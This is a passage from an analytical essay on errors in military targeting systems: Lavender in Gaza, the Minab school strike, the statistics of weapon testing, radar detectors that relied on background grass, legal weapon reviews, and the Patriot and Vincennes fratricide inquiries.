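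The officers said that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, trained Lavender on information about known operatives. International Business Times UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets* explains that the program then searched the rest of the population for the same features and gave a high rating to people with several incriminating ones. One source told Abraham that the training data also included employees of the Hamas-run internal security ministry and civil defence workers, whom he did not regard as militants. If he is right, the program was trained from the start to treat a rescue worker's pattern of calls as a sign of being a fighter, and nobody had to write an explicit instruction to attack rescue workers.

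The officers said that when the army lowered the rating needed to mark someone as a Hamas operative, the list grew and police and civil defence staff appeared on it more often. Four of the six said that it held as many as 37,000 men at one stage early in the war. An earlier change of policy mattered at least as much. According to Fortune (2024), the army reserved this kind of targeting for people it had assessed as senior operatives before the attack of 7 October 2023, and reportedly extended it to junior ones afterwards. Commanders made that decision, and the list could not have reached 37,000 names if they had kept to senior operatives.

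Abraham's sources said that staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand about two weeks into the war. They found that about 90% were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then gave general approval to use the lists. At a 10% error rate, about 3,700 of 37,000 men would be wrongly marked. The true number could well be higher, because the sample does not show the error rate among names that a lower threshold added later. Suppose 20,000 names have an error rate of 10%, and the army lowers the threshold to add 17,000 more, of which 30% are wrong. The list then contains 7,100 errors, or 19%, though officers might still quote 10%.

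What the checkers counted as an error also matters. If they asked only whether a man was affiliated with Hamas, a traffic policeman on the Hamas government's payroll could pass as a correct match. So could an operative who had given his phone away. In a passage quoted by Common Dreams, one officer told Abraham that people often gave their phones to a son, an older brother or a stranger, whom the army then bombed at home with his family. He said most of Lavender's mistakes were of this kind. An American drone operator had described the same weakness ten years earlier, saying "we're targeting a cell phone" in the hope that the right man was holding it.

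A person approved each strike, but officers had no duty to examine the raw intelligence, according to the summary in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024). One source said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp" for the machine's decisions and normally spent about "20 seconds" on a target, just to make sure it was a man. This check could reveal that a woman had the phone, but not that a target's brother had it or that the training data had put a man in the wrong category.

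The Israeli military denies the central claims. It said it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" or tries to predict who is one, and that its analysts must verify targets independently, according to The Washington Times (2024). It called Lavender "simply a database" for comparing intelligence sources, according to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). In its response to the Guardian, it said it directs its strikes only at military targets and operatives and follows the rules of proportionality and precaution. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes, but had acknowledged the previous November that it used "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", according to an article in the AI Incident Database.

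The two accounts conflict less over the checks than they first appear to. An army can require independent verification while analysts under pressure spend 20 seconds on it, so the written rule does not disprove the officers' account. The accounts do directly contradict each other on whether the software rated people as likely militants. Six officers with direct experience say it did, which is substantial evidence, and several of the details they gave would have been embarrassing to admit. But the officers are anonymous, and nobody outside the military has examined the program or the sample. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems, but that the evidence suggests AI was used more for speed than for accuracy.

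Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, and that using them risked breaking the laws of war. The objection is to using rough estimates where the law requires the attacker to distinguish civilians from fighters. This doesn't mean that every name or building the tools suggested was wrong.

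### The Minab school in 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first morning of an American campaign against Iran, US forces hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Baker (2026), in *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing*, puts the dead at 175 to 180, most of them girls aged seven to twelve. Much of the press asked whether Anthropic's chatbot Claude had chosen the school. Baker argues that language models had nothing to do with the targeting and that choices people had made over many years led to the strike.

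*Following up on bombing of Al Minab* (XUNICEF News and Views, 2026) says that, in Baker's account, failures of human judgement kept the school on a target list for a decade. Baker's article is a journalist's investigation, and an official inquiry with access to the list could change the account. If the account is right, the error resembles a specification error more than a false match. The building was already on the list, so a bomb could hit it as ordered without any detector mistaking a classroom for a barracks.

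Baker also discusses Maven, the American programme whose image labelling Afina described, as part of the systems that now manage targets. Such software can make an old target list more dangerous without choosing any targets itself. If the same staff use it to process ten times as many entries in a morning, each entry gets a tenth of the attention, and an outdated one is more likely to be approved. The people running the software decide whether to use it this way or to search the list for entries that nobody has reviewed for years.

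### What removing the approval would change

Approval in these programmes took anywhere from 20 seconds to 58 days, so the effect of removing it would vary. In the slow American process, officials could read a file, ask for more intelligence or decide that a suspect was worth more alive. A weapon firing on SKYNET's score would have attacked the owner of a phone without taking into account that he ran a news bureau, because his employer was not one of the features SKYNET measured.

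In the case of Lavender, human approval seems to have been a weak safeguard. If reviewers typically spent 20 seconds on each name, reviewing all 37,000 would have taken about 206 hours. Removing this step would then have saved the army little labour and changed the outcome for few people, because the reviewers were checking for something that hardly bore on whether the match was right. Spending half an hour on each name would have taken 18,500 hours, which 100 analysts working eight-hour days could finish in just over three weeks. The army could therefore have checked the names more thoroughly, but this would have slowed the campaign.

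Even poor human review limits the pace of strikes, because analysts can approve only so many in a day. If a commander lowers the threshold, the new names join a queue, and somebody may notice that it now includes police officers. If weapons act on the list directly, they can strike the added people as soon as they find them, and the deaths may be the first sign of a mistake.

The public learned about the 20 seconds and the changing threshold because officers who had done the reviews found the work troubling and told a reporter. Without human reviewers, there would have been no such witnesses. A well-kept engagement log could preserve more exact information than the officers' memories, including each man's rating and the threshold on the day he died, but only people with the army's permission could read it.

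One counterargument is that nominal approval attaches someone's name to every strike, usually that of a junior person, and makes it easy to treat a wrongful killing as that person's error. The record may show that a lieutenant confirmed the target was a man, but omit whoever decided that a rescue worker's phone looked like a fighter's. Without that approval, the obvious people to question would be those who chose the training data and lowered the threshold.

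## Whether testing and review can find the error before use

Defenders of written targeting rules expect reviewers to catch a bad criterion before anyone dies, as the army at the checkpoint did when it tested its speed limit against a month of traffic. Critics expect such a criterion to pass every check, because the weapon does exactly what its makers asked for. Who is right depends largely on the kind of error, since a check that easily finds a bug may be useless for finding a specification error.

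### What each examination can reveal

A careful reader could have found the Patriot's timing bug in the program's code. A field trial of a few hours would not have revealed it, because the timing error would still have been too small to make the system lose the target. Testers could have set the clock in a simulation to 100 hours and seen the failure in minutes, if they had thought to try a run time so much longer than the designers expected. Testing also helps only when someone acts on the results, which did not always happen with the Patriot.

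Nobody can tell from a learned detector's weights how many lorries it will wrongly match, so testers have to show it lorries and count the errors. Field trials use real sensors in real conditions but cover few cases. Testers can simulate as many cases as they want, but Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *ATRNet-STAR* that simulated radar images of vehicles differ from measured ones in the background, the reflections and the graininess. An error rate measured in simulation therefore may not hold in the field.

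| Examination | Bug | Statistical error | Specification error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the code | Often finds it | Gives no rate for a learned detector | Shows a bad written rule, but only the category names of a learned detector |
| Simulation | Finds faults that need long or unusual runs | Gives a rate for simulated scenes | Shows it only if someone adds bystanders and marks them as wrong to hit |
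| Field trial | Finds faults that appear in the time available | Gives a rate for one place, from few cases | Shows it only if someone brings the lorry or the ambulance |
| Weapon review | Depends on the engineers' findings | Depends on the testers' figures | Can find it, if the reviewer sees the real criterion |

In a weapon review, a state checks a new weapon against the law, whereas engineers usually check it against its specification.

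### Why a test written from the specification cannot show that it is wrong

Testing the mine with the profile "heavier than 10 kg" would not reveal the error, because the testers check only whether the mine follows its profile. It passes if it stays inert with 8 kg on its plate and explodes with 12 kg. A three-year-old child typically weighs more than 10 kg, so if they tested that weight, the mine would have to explode to pass. More trials would only make the testers more certain that it explodes at that weight and would therefore kill a child.

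The same reasoning applies to any weapon. Let S be the set of things the weapon is specified to strike, W the set it actually strikes, and L the set it may lawfully strike. A test written from the specification compares W with S. A specification error is anything in S but not in L. Because the test doesn't use L, no number of trials can reveal such an error, and a weapon for which W equals S gets a perfect score whatever L contains.

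To find the error, testers need expected answers from somewhere else. Engineers call this validation, which checks that a product does what it should, as opposed to verification, which checks that it meets its specification. For Moyes's engine-heat detector, validation could be as simple as driving a milk lorry past it. Validation is harder when people dispute the correct answer, as with the al-Jalaa Tower in Gaza. Testers could then ask two groups to label the same cases separately and examine where they disagree, but that works only if the groups don't share assumptions.

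Official definitions can also hide a specification error. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), adopts an American definition of failure as a loss of intended function or an inability to perform "as intended or designed". It defines an accident as a failure that harms people nobody meant to harm, or harms people at an unintended time or place. Suppose someone deliberately includes traffic policemen in a target profile and the weapon kills them when and where intended. Under these definitions, this is neither a failure nor an accident, so a safety test based on them would not detect a problem. The definitions work better for unintended mistakes, and UNIDIR does list civilian objects that falsely match a target profile among the causes of failure, along with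 coding errors and insufficient testing.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a detector wrongly matches a share p of non-targets. If testers show it n of them, chosen independently, the probability that it makes no wrong match at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean result at 95% confidence rules out any p for which this probability is below 5%. The limit is where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

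For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. After 300 trials without a wrong match, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 such trials, and each wrong match in the test raises the number of trials needed.

| Wrong matches in the test | Non-targets needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
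| 2 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7,800 |

A machine that wrongly matches 1 in 1,000 non-targets and scans 10,000 of them a day will make about ten wrong matches a day. Limiting it to one a month would require a rate of 1 in 300,000, and showing that rate would take 900,000 trials without a wrong match. The road where only two in a thousand vehicles are military requires a rate of 1 in 4,700, which would take about 14,000 such trials to show.

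Good detectors can also fail the test. One with a true rate of wrong matches of 1 in 2,000, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a wrong match. To have a 90% chance, a detector needs a true rate of about 1 in 28,000. Developers under pressure may respond by adjusting the software and retesting until it passes. If they test ten versions, each with a true rate of 1 in 1,000, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass by luck. A reviewer who sees only the successful test would not know about the other nine.

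Firing 3,000 live munitions to test a detector is impractical, but armies can run its software thousands of times on recorded sensor data. These trials are hard to keep independent. If 3,000 images show the same 30 lorries from slightly different angles, and each lorry either always matches or never does, the testers have run only 30 trials. Even if they find no errors, they can rule out only error rates above about 10%, at 95% confidence.

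*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) holds that the law requires the user to have "reasonable certainty about the effects" of the weapon in the attack. A test that finds no errors supports that certainty only where the surroundings resemble those of the test, because the 3/n limit on the error rate applies to the population from which the testers drew their cases. Research on radar images shows that this condition can fail badly for learned detectors.

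### Detectors that recognised the grass

Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture of the ground from echoes that an aircraft collects along its flight path, and it works at night and through cloud. In the 1990s the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the US Air Force Research Laboratory funded a collection of such images called MSTAR. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) lists the ten types of ground vehicle in the public part, which include tanks, armoured personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. According to Liu and colleagues, more than half the studies of target recognition in radar images still use MSTAR.

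In the standard test, researchers train a program on images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees and test it on images taken at 15 degrees. Both sets show the same individual vehicles in the same configurations. Modern programs score about 99%.

In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, a single-author preprint with public code, Shaya (2026) tested how much of that score depends on the vehicle. Shaya cropped each image to 128 by 128 pixels and blanked out the middle 96 by 96, which removed the vehicle and left a frame of grassland 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested on these frames named the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The same kind of network scored 99.1% on full images and 98.5% on images showing only the 64 by 64 pixels around the vehicle.

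This shows that the grass holds enough information to identify most of the vehicles, but not that a network given the whole image uses the grass, since the vehicle alone is also enough. Older experiments that Shaya summarises provide better evidence. Belloni and colleagues took a trained program that scored 98% and removed the background from its images, and its accuracy fell to 33%. When they removed the vehicle instead, its accuracy was 27%. Some of the fall may be due to the images looking odd with a piece missing, but Geng and colleagues kept the images whole and swapped in different backgrounds, and accuracy still fell to between 50 and 60%.

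Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, found that the contrast between vehicle and background differed by vehicle type in the same way in the training and test images, so the grass around a vehicle could reveal its type. They suggest that the height, density and water content of the vegetation could change its radar echoes, though the scenes were all flat grassland. Details of how the images were collected might show whether this explanation is right, but they are not public.

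No specification told the program to match grass. A reviewer who read the category list would have found ten ordinary vehicle names, and one who ran the standard test would have seen a score of 99%. The test could not reveal the problem because its images had the same grass as the training images. Specialists still found it early. Schumacher and colleagues warned in 2004 and 2005 that programs were relying on the shared background, after comparing results on MSTAR with those on other data or looking closely at how the images overlapped. Inspection before use can therefore find such a flaw, but in this case it took people who suspected the test itself.

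### Accuracy when the surroundings change

Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, built a larger collection to replace MSTAR. It covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes: a city, a factory, woodland, bare soil and a sandstone area. They tested ten recognition models, changing one condition at a time between training and testing. Random guessing would identify the vehicle type correctly 2.5% of the time.

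| What differed between training and test | Accuracy, worst to best of ten models |
|---|---|
| Nothing (images divided at random) | 76.4–96.4% |
| Scene: trained on open ground, tested in city, factory and woodland | 12.9–33.6% |
| Steepness of view: trained at 15°, tested at 30° to 60° | 21.8–43.1% |
| Side of the vehicle facing the radar | 14.9–29.0% |
| Radar frequency band | 60.9–89.2% |
| Polarisation of the radar waves | 49.0–84.6% |

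The models performed fairly well with a different radar band and badly with a different place or angle. Their error rates are not rates of wrongful strikes, because the models had to name the exact type of vehicle, and confusing two makes of lorry would make no difference to a weapon that spares both. But the results show that a high score in one setting is a poor guide to performance in another, even when the vehicles are the same.

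The drop in the scene test is probably not due to its smaller training set, which had about 19,600 images against 68,100. In Shaya's results, a network trained on the same smaller set scored 96.8% on other images from the training scenes and 22.8% on the new scenes. The higher scores are probably too high, though. When images are divided at random, near-copies of the same view of the same vehicle can end up in both the training and test sets, so a program may do well by memorizing them.

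Background accounts for part of the failure. With the vehicle blanked out, Shaya's network scored 75.6% in the training scenes and 6.9% in new ones, so what it had learned about the ground was almost useless there. Showing the network only the vehicle raised its score in new scenes from 22.8% to 30.8%, but this leaves most of the loss unexplained. Liu's team points to trees and buildings, which hide parts of a vehicle and add echoes. A detector that no longer relied on background would therefore still fail in towns.

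More specialised training didn't fix the problem either. SARATR-X, a model first trained on about 180,000 radar images, matched Shaya's ordinary network on full MSTAR images, with both scoring 99.1%. But it scored 79.2% on the grass frames, against 73.3% for the ordinary network. A buyer comparing only the full-image scores would not have seen this difference.

Gaps in the training data can do more harm when the rest of the data is good. In another experiment, Shaya trained networks on vehicles seen from 15 degrees and tested them at 60. When none of the 40 types had training images at 60 degrees, accuracy was 22.4%. When 30 types had them and ten did not, accuracy on those ten fell to 9.0%, and the network misidentified 89.5% of their images as one of the other 30. Random guessing would have done so for 75%. The network had apparently learned that any vehicle seen from 60 degrees must be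 one of those 30 types.

If a weapon's developers have collected images of tanks from every angle but of tractors from only a few, the same effect could cause the software to mistake a tractor seen from an unfamiliar angle for a tank. The experiment used only civilian vehicles, so it doesn't measure how often this would happen. Shaya describes the wrong answers as confident, but the network had no "unknown" category and the published results include no confidence scores, so requiring a high score before firing might have ruled out some of them. Shaya proposes comparing the viewing angle with that of the nearest training image for each type and passing the case to an analyst if the gap is large. An autonomous weapon has no analyst, so it would have to hold fire.

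Opponents also try to deceive sensors, and a detector's good score on unaltered scenes is weak evidence of how it will behave when they do.

### What explanation methods show a reviewer

Explanation methods are techniques for finding which parts of an input affected a model's answer. One common kind colours an image by how strongly each area influenced the result. In a 2018 study that Shaya cites, Heiligers and Huizing used this kind on a program that scored 97.6% on MSTAR. They found that the program relied on the background for six of the ten vehicle types.

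Li and colleagues put numbers on this with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. They treated the vehicle, its radar shadow and the background as three players. They replaced regions with noise in every combination, recorded the model's score for the correct type each time, and measured how much the score rose when the background came back. If v is the score with the listed regions visible, and b, t and s stand for background, target and shadow, the background's contribution is

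⅓[v(b) − v(none)] + ⅙[v(b,t) − v(t)] + ⅙[v(b,s) − v(s)] + ⅓[v(b,t,s) − v(t,s)].

The background's share was between 27% and 50% in eight models that scored from 93% to 98% on the standard test. In four of them, the background contributed more than the vehicle did. The most accurate model, at 98.2%, also had the largest background share, so choosing a detector by its test score would have meant choosing the one that relied most on the background. When the team evened out the contrast between vehicle and background, the background's share fell, which confirms that contrast was one of the clues, but the larger models still used the texture of the ground.

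These methods can give a reviewer good grounds to reject a detector, but they are less useful for approving one. The Shapley figures depend on what the researchers put in place of a missing region, and on vehicle outlines that don't always fit the real image. They describe the images tested and may not hold for other scenes. They also show which parts of an image influenced the detector, but not how it used them. For example, a finding that half the evidence came from the background doesn't show whether the grass was wet or tall, and the researchers needed a further experiment to identify contrast as a cause.

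An explanation that looks sound can also hide a specification error. In the earlier example, the detector's labellers marked every canvas-covered lorry as military. A map of the detector's attention might highlight only the canvas, not the road or the trees. The reviewer would see that the model was relying on the vehicle, as it should, and could easily miss that the labels were wrong. Only someone who asked why the labellers treated canvas as a sign of a military vehicle would find the error.

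Shaya's background test requires two extra training runs per setting, which a developer can easily do but a ministry without the training images cannot. Goussac and Liivoja (2026) observe in *Legal Reviews of Military AI* that private companies hold much of the information and expertise needed for a review, although the state remains responsible for conducting it.

### What a weapon review can detect

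American reviewers ask whether a weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate or belongs to a prohibited category, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. A pressure mine's rule is simple enough that a lawyer can ask whether a child would set it off. A learned detector with a bad label is more likely to pass review, because a weapon that cannot safely operate in a town may still be lawful in an empty desert. Reviewers can attach restrictions, and Goussac and Liivoja argue that for AI they should set out the conditions of lawful use instead of giving a single yes or no. To set those conditions, reviewers need to know where the detector fails, and they depend on the tests for that.

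Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, thinks reviewers needn't be technologists but must be able to understand how developers trained the system and what the test results mean. A lawyer who knows the 3/n rule can ask how many trials support a claim of 99.9%, and one who has heard of MSTAR can ask whether the test data came from the same place as the training data. Perhaps few states have anyone who can ask such questions. More than 170 states are parties to the protocol that requires reviews, but Buchan cites a 2019 count of fewer than 20 states known to conduct them.

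Shared standards might help. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) proposes international protocols for validating these weapons, which each government would carry out with its own staff to avoid revealing secrets. These could require fresh scenes, a minimum number of trials and a background test. They would help less if the government had chosen a bad criterion, because it would also supply the expected answers.

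### Updates after the review

A review covers only the version of the software that the reviewers examined. According to the Lieber Institute article, armies at war want to change detectors "sometimes in hours", and Ukraine and Russia are rapidly innovating in response to each other. Under American army policy, a fielded weapon's legal opinion becomes invalid if soldiers substantially change the weapon's intended use or expected effects. The article leaves it to the army to decide whether retraining a detector on new examples counts as such a change.

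Retraining can also change how a detector responds to other vehicles, so it is useful to run the old and new versions on the same recorded scenes and look only at the cases where they disagree. This requires no labels, and the 3/n rule applies. If the versions agree on 3,000 independent scenes, they probably differ in fewer than 1 in 1,000 scenes of that kind. But the upper limit on the error rate rises with each update. If tests show that a detector makes at most 1 wrong match in 1,000 scenes and that an update changes at most 1 result in 1,000, the updated detector could make 2 wrong matches in 1,000, and testers can be less than 95% confident in that combined limit. After ten such updates the limit would be 11 in 1,000, unless testers ran a new full trial.

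Recorded scenes also go out of date. If the software is updated because the enemy has started using a new vehicle, testing the update requires images of that vehicle and of civilian vehicles that look like it, and the old recordings may contain neither.

The Lieber Institute article suggests having lawyers in combat units do a first review, with headquarters approving the weapon as it matures. This would shorten the wait, but Buchan doubts that commanders and their legal advisers in the field will always have the technical knowledge to judge an AI system, or be able to reach experts who do. A unit lawyer could read and understand a changed speed limit in an afternoon, but would probably have to rely on the engineer's word that a retrained detector still worked.

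## Whether investigators find the encoded decision after a wrongful strike

If testing and review miss a bad criterion, investigators may still find it after someone has died. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. Investigators had an unusually good chance of finding a bad criterion because nobody could claim the airmen were lawful targets and the governments involved were on good terms. They found one that was far too broad, but neither government's published findings name the people who chose it.

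### The two shootings of 2003

In this war the Patriots' main task was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, they had no general air-defence role but could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait as the second of a pair. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, reports that as the Tornado began its descent, a symbol on a Patriot crew's radar display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent the aircraft an electronic "friend or foe" query and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed, and killed both men aboard.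 MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) names them as Kevin Main and David Williams.

On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Nathan White. CBS News reported that early accounts conflicted over whether Iraqi or American fire had hit him. US Central Command, which ran the war, finished its inquiry more than 20 months later. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the inquiry found that two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile. Each unit's report made the others seem more credible, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched. The published summary did not explain how anyone could mistake an aircraft for a much faster missile.

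John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, gives a different account in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He writes that after the Tornado's loss, commanders kept launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before firing. Radar interference then made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer serving as tactical director told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, in which the system fires unless a person stops it, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker found no ballistic missile and homed in on White's aircraft.

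The two accounts differ on whether anyone decided to fire. Central Command says the command centre ordered the launch. Hawley says an officer gave what he thought was a harmless order and the software then fired, which made the Patriot an autonomous weapon system for those moments. Hawley's account deserves weight because his team had read documents from the official inquiries, though he calls it "a mostly personal story" and published it 14 years after the event.

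*Machine Failing* (Ding 2024), a study of software in military accidents, describes a possible source of the interference. When Patriot radars were close together and tracking the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile tracks. If that happened here, the second battery's report was not independent confirmation, because the radars had produced the error together.

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by American Patriots in the war. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two hit friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18%. (Ding's figure of three in 12 includes an American F-16 that fired on a Patriot radar.) Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the Patriots shot down only one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties. The error rate per engagement was still high because there were so few enemy missiles to engage.

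With nine real missiles, keeping wrong engagements to 1% of all engagements would have required an error rate of about one in 450,000 flights. By the 3/n rule, showing that a system met that rate would take roughly 1.35 million flights without an error. These figures are rough, because some aircraft never came near a battery and others passed several.

### What the British inquiry found in the criteria

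The Patriot's computer classified missiles partly by their flight path. Whoever wrote its criteria for anti-radiation missiles had drawn on the many types available worldwide, which made the criteria "very broad". The British board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. It listed them as one of eight contributory factors. The other seven were:

- The rules of engagement were too weak to stop a crew from firing at a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified.
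- Instructors had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had covered generic threats but not Iraqi ones or false alarms.
- The battery was working alone. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture.
- The battery lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
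- The Tornado's encrypted identification signal, Mode 4, had a fault, probably a power failure of which the aircrew had no warning.
- Planners had written the return procedures without considering where the Patriots were and where their missiles could reach.
- The instructions for flying without working identification were misleading.

The criteria alone were therefore not enough to cause the shooting. The board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented it, and that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about a minute to decide, while Hawley's 2007 report gives less than ten seconds. The Cove, an Australian Army website, puts the time from classification to destruction at three minutes. These figures may measure different intervals, but a published, timestamped log would have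 resolved the discrepancy.

The Tornado was following the coalition's published speeds and heights for a return to base. The coalition had told pilots to fly a path that its own missile system could classify as an attack if their identification failed. Such failures were foreseeable because Mode 4 had already performed poorly in many training exercises, according to the Defense Science Board. Someone could have found the conflict before the war by comparing the landing procedures with the missile system's criteria.

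This was a specification error, because the criteria were wrong for Iraq. Broad criteria can be useful, since a profile tailored to one country's weapons may miss a missile that nobody knew it had. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, a master's thesis at MIT, suggests that the criteria were broad because the Army stations Patriots all over the world. That explains the design but not why the criteria weren't narrowed for Iraq. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, Iraq fired no anti-radiation weapons in the war. If so, everything in Iraqi or Kuwaiti airspace that matched this profile was a false positive.

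US Central Command investigated the same shooting and attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the query. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), it found no negligence by the Patriot crew, and nobody was charged or disciplined. That brief report does not mention the criteria. The two inquiries shared their evidence, so their findings differ in emphasis. National loyalty can't fully explain the difference, because the British board also faulted its own side's aircraft and instructions.

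Ding argues that boards of inquiry usually avoid questions of system design because the military operators who sit on them don't want to implicate senior procurement officials. The British board did examine a weapon's design, but its case is consistent with this argument. Another country had bought the weapon, so the board had no procurement officials of its own to protect on that point.

### What the Army's own tests had shown

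The finding of no negligence covered a crew that had about a minute to act, but Hawley examined the preceding two decades. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team read inquiry documents, interviewed staff, watched crews train, and later reviewed old test reports.

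It found that a series of operational tests had already shown the Patriot misclassifying what it tracked. Software upgrades had not fully fixed the problem, and neither crew training nor operating procedures mentioned it. Developers assumed that operators would make up for the known errors, but nobody tested that assumption. After apparent successes against Iraqi missiles in 1991, the Army's air-defence branch encouraged crews to trust the system without question. Hawley therefore warns against blaming the operators too much, since they did what their instructors had taught them.

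Part of the trouble was that how evaluators labeled a problem found in Army testing could decide whether anyone had to respond. When a test reveals an equipment fault, the program manager must produce a "get well" plan, and an evaluator monitors its progress. When a test reveals poor training, the evaluator can tell the responsible command but can't demand a plan. Hawley found that evaluators had often dismissed human-performance problems as training matters that someone could deal with later, and that mostly nobody did.

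In Hawley's later account, an engineer at the Patriot's main contractor told him that the automatic mode's firing logic came from Safeguard, a system built to stop Soviet nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A very low firing threshold might make sense there, because missing a nuclear warhead would be disastrous and few friendly aircraft fly at that height. Neither condition held over Kuwait. When the Army first fielded the Patriot, it told crews not to use automatic mode, but commanders came to rely on it after the 1991 war. This shows how a judgment made for one war can remain in the code used in another, though the story rests on one conversation and concerns the firing logic, not the anti-radiation-missile criteria.

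Hawley had a stake in the argument, because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, to no effect. He also had unusual access, wrote for an Army laboratory, and criticised his own specialty for missing the problem. The weakest part of his account is the lack of misclassification rates from the tests, without which readers cannot judge how clearly the tests had shown the problem. Ding cites other research for the more specific claim that, before the war, testers had seen the Patriot misclassify aircraft as anti-radiation missiles.

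### What changed, and who answered for the criteria

The Army changed the software in a version called Post-Deployment Build 6, which was meant to correct many of the faults the war had exposed. In its operational test, Hawley still saw simulated shootings of friendly aircraft "all-too-frequently", along with lost tracks and broken connections like those of 2003. He adds that the request to release the software mostly ignored the training problems. By 2017 the Army had added more oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications, but similar errors still occurred when tests did not follow the script. The most effective measure may have been the Air Force's decision, after White's death, to take away the Patriots' authority to fire without its approval, even in self-defence.

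It is harder to tell whether anyone narrowed the criteria. Hawley does not mention such a change when describing the new version. The Defense Science Board called for changes in software, displays and training, but its full report is classified, and according to the public summary there was "often insufficient data" to determine exact causes. The Ministry of Defence's summary includes five of the British board's 12 recommendations and three more from a senior commander. These eight include better warnings in the Tornado's cockpit and closer coordination of airspace, but not narrower criteria. The closest is a request that British liaison officers follow up on American actions.

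There is also no public sign that anyone answered for the criteria. The only punishment Hawley mentions is a reprimand, which an Army board recommended for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought it unwarranted. Central Command told The Washington Post in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted, so it may have rejected the recommendation. The only person an inquiry proposed to punish had seconds to act, while the people who wrote the criteria, approved them for Iraq or left known errors out of the training had months or years.

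### The Vincennes, where the recorded data contradicted the crew

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft and helped classify them. According to Ding, the official inquiry found that Aegis had correctly shown the airliner climbing, while the crew reported it descending towards the ship like an attacking fighter. The recorded data contradict the common account of the case as a failure of automation, and investigators blamed human error under stress.

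Without that record, investigators might well have accepted the crew's account, since several crew members agreed on it. In the Tornado's case, even a perfect log would have supported the mistake, because it would have correctly shown an object coming down towards the battery, no reply to the query, and a match with the criteria. The British board found the error by comparing the criteria with the weapons Iraq was likely to have.

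The finding that the computer had not given false data left open whether its designers had contributed to the crew's mistake. The display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare altitude readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the developer, RCA, told Ding that he had argued in the 1970s for an indicator that would show this, and had ended up screaming at his boss.

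A later reconstruction points to a second flaw. Aegis may have automatically changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to a Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. When the crew asked about the old number, they would have received the wrong aircraft's data. Others think the crew mistook a falling distance for a falling altitude.

Nobody can show that a better display would have saved the airliner, and Jaffe was recalling an argument he had lost decades earlier. Ding's evidence about the scope of the inquiry is firmer. The inquiry's 153-page report refers to the captain more than 70 times but never to RCA. Investigators could therefore use the machine's record to correct the crew without asking why the designers had made it so hard to read.

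### What evidence an investigation needs

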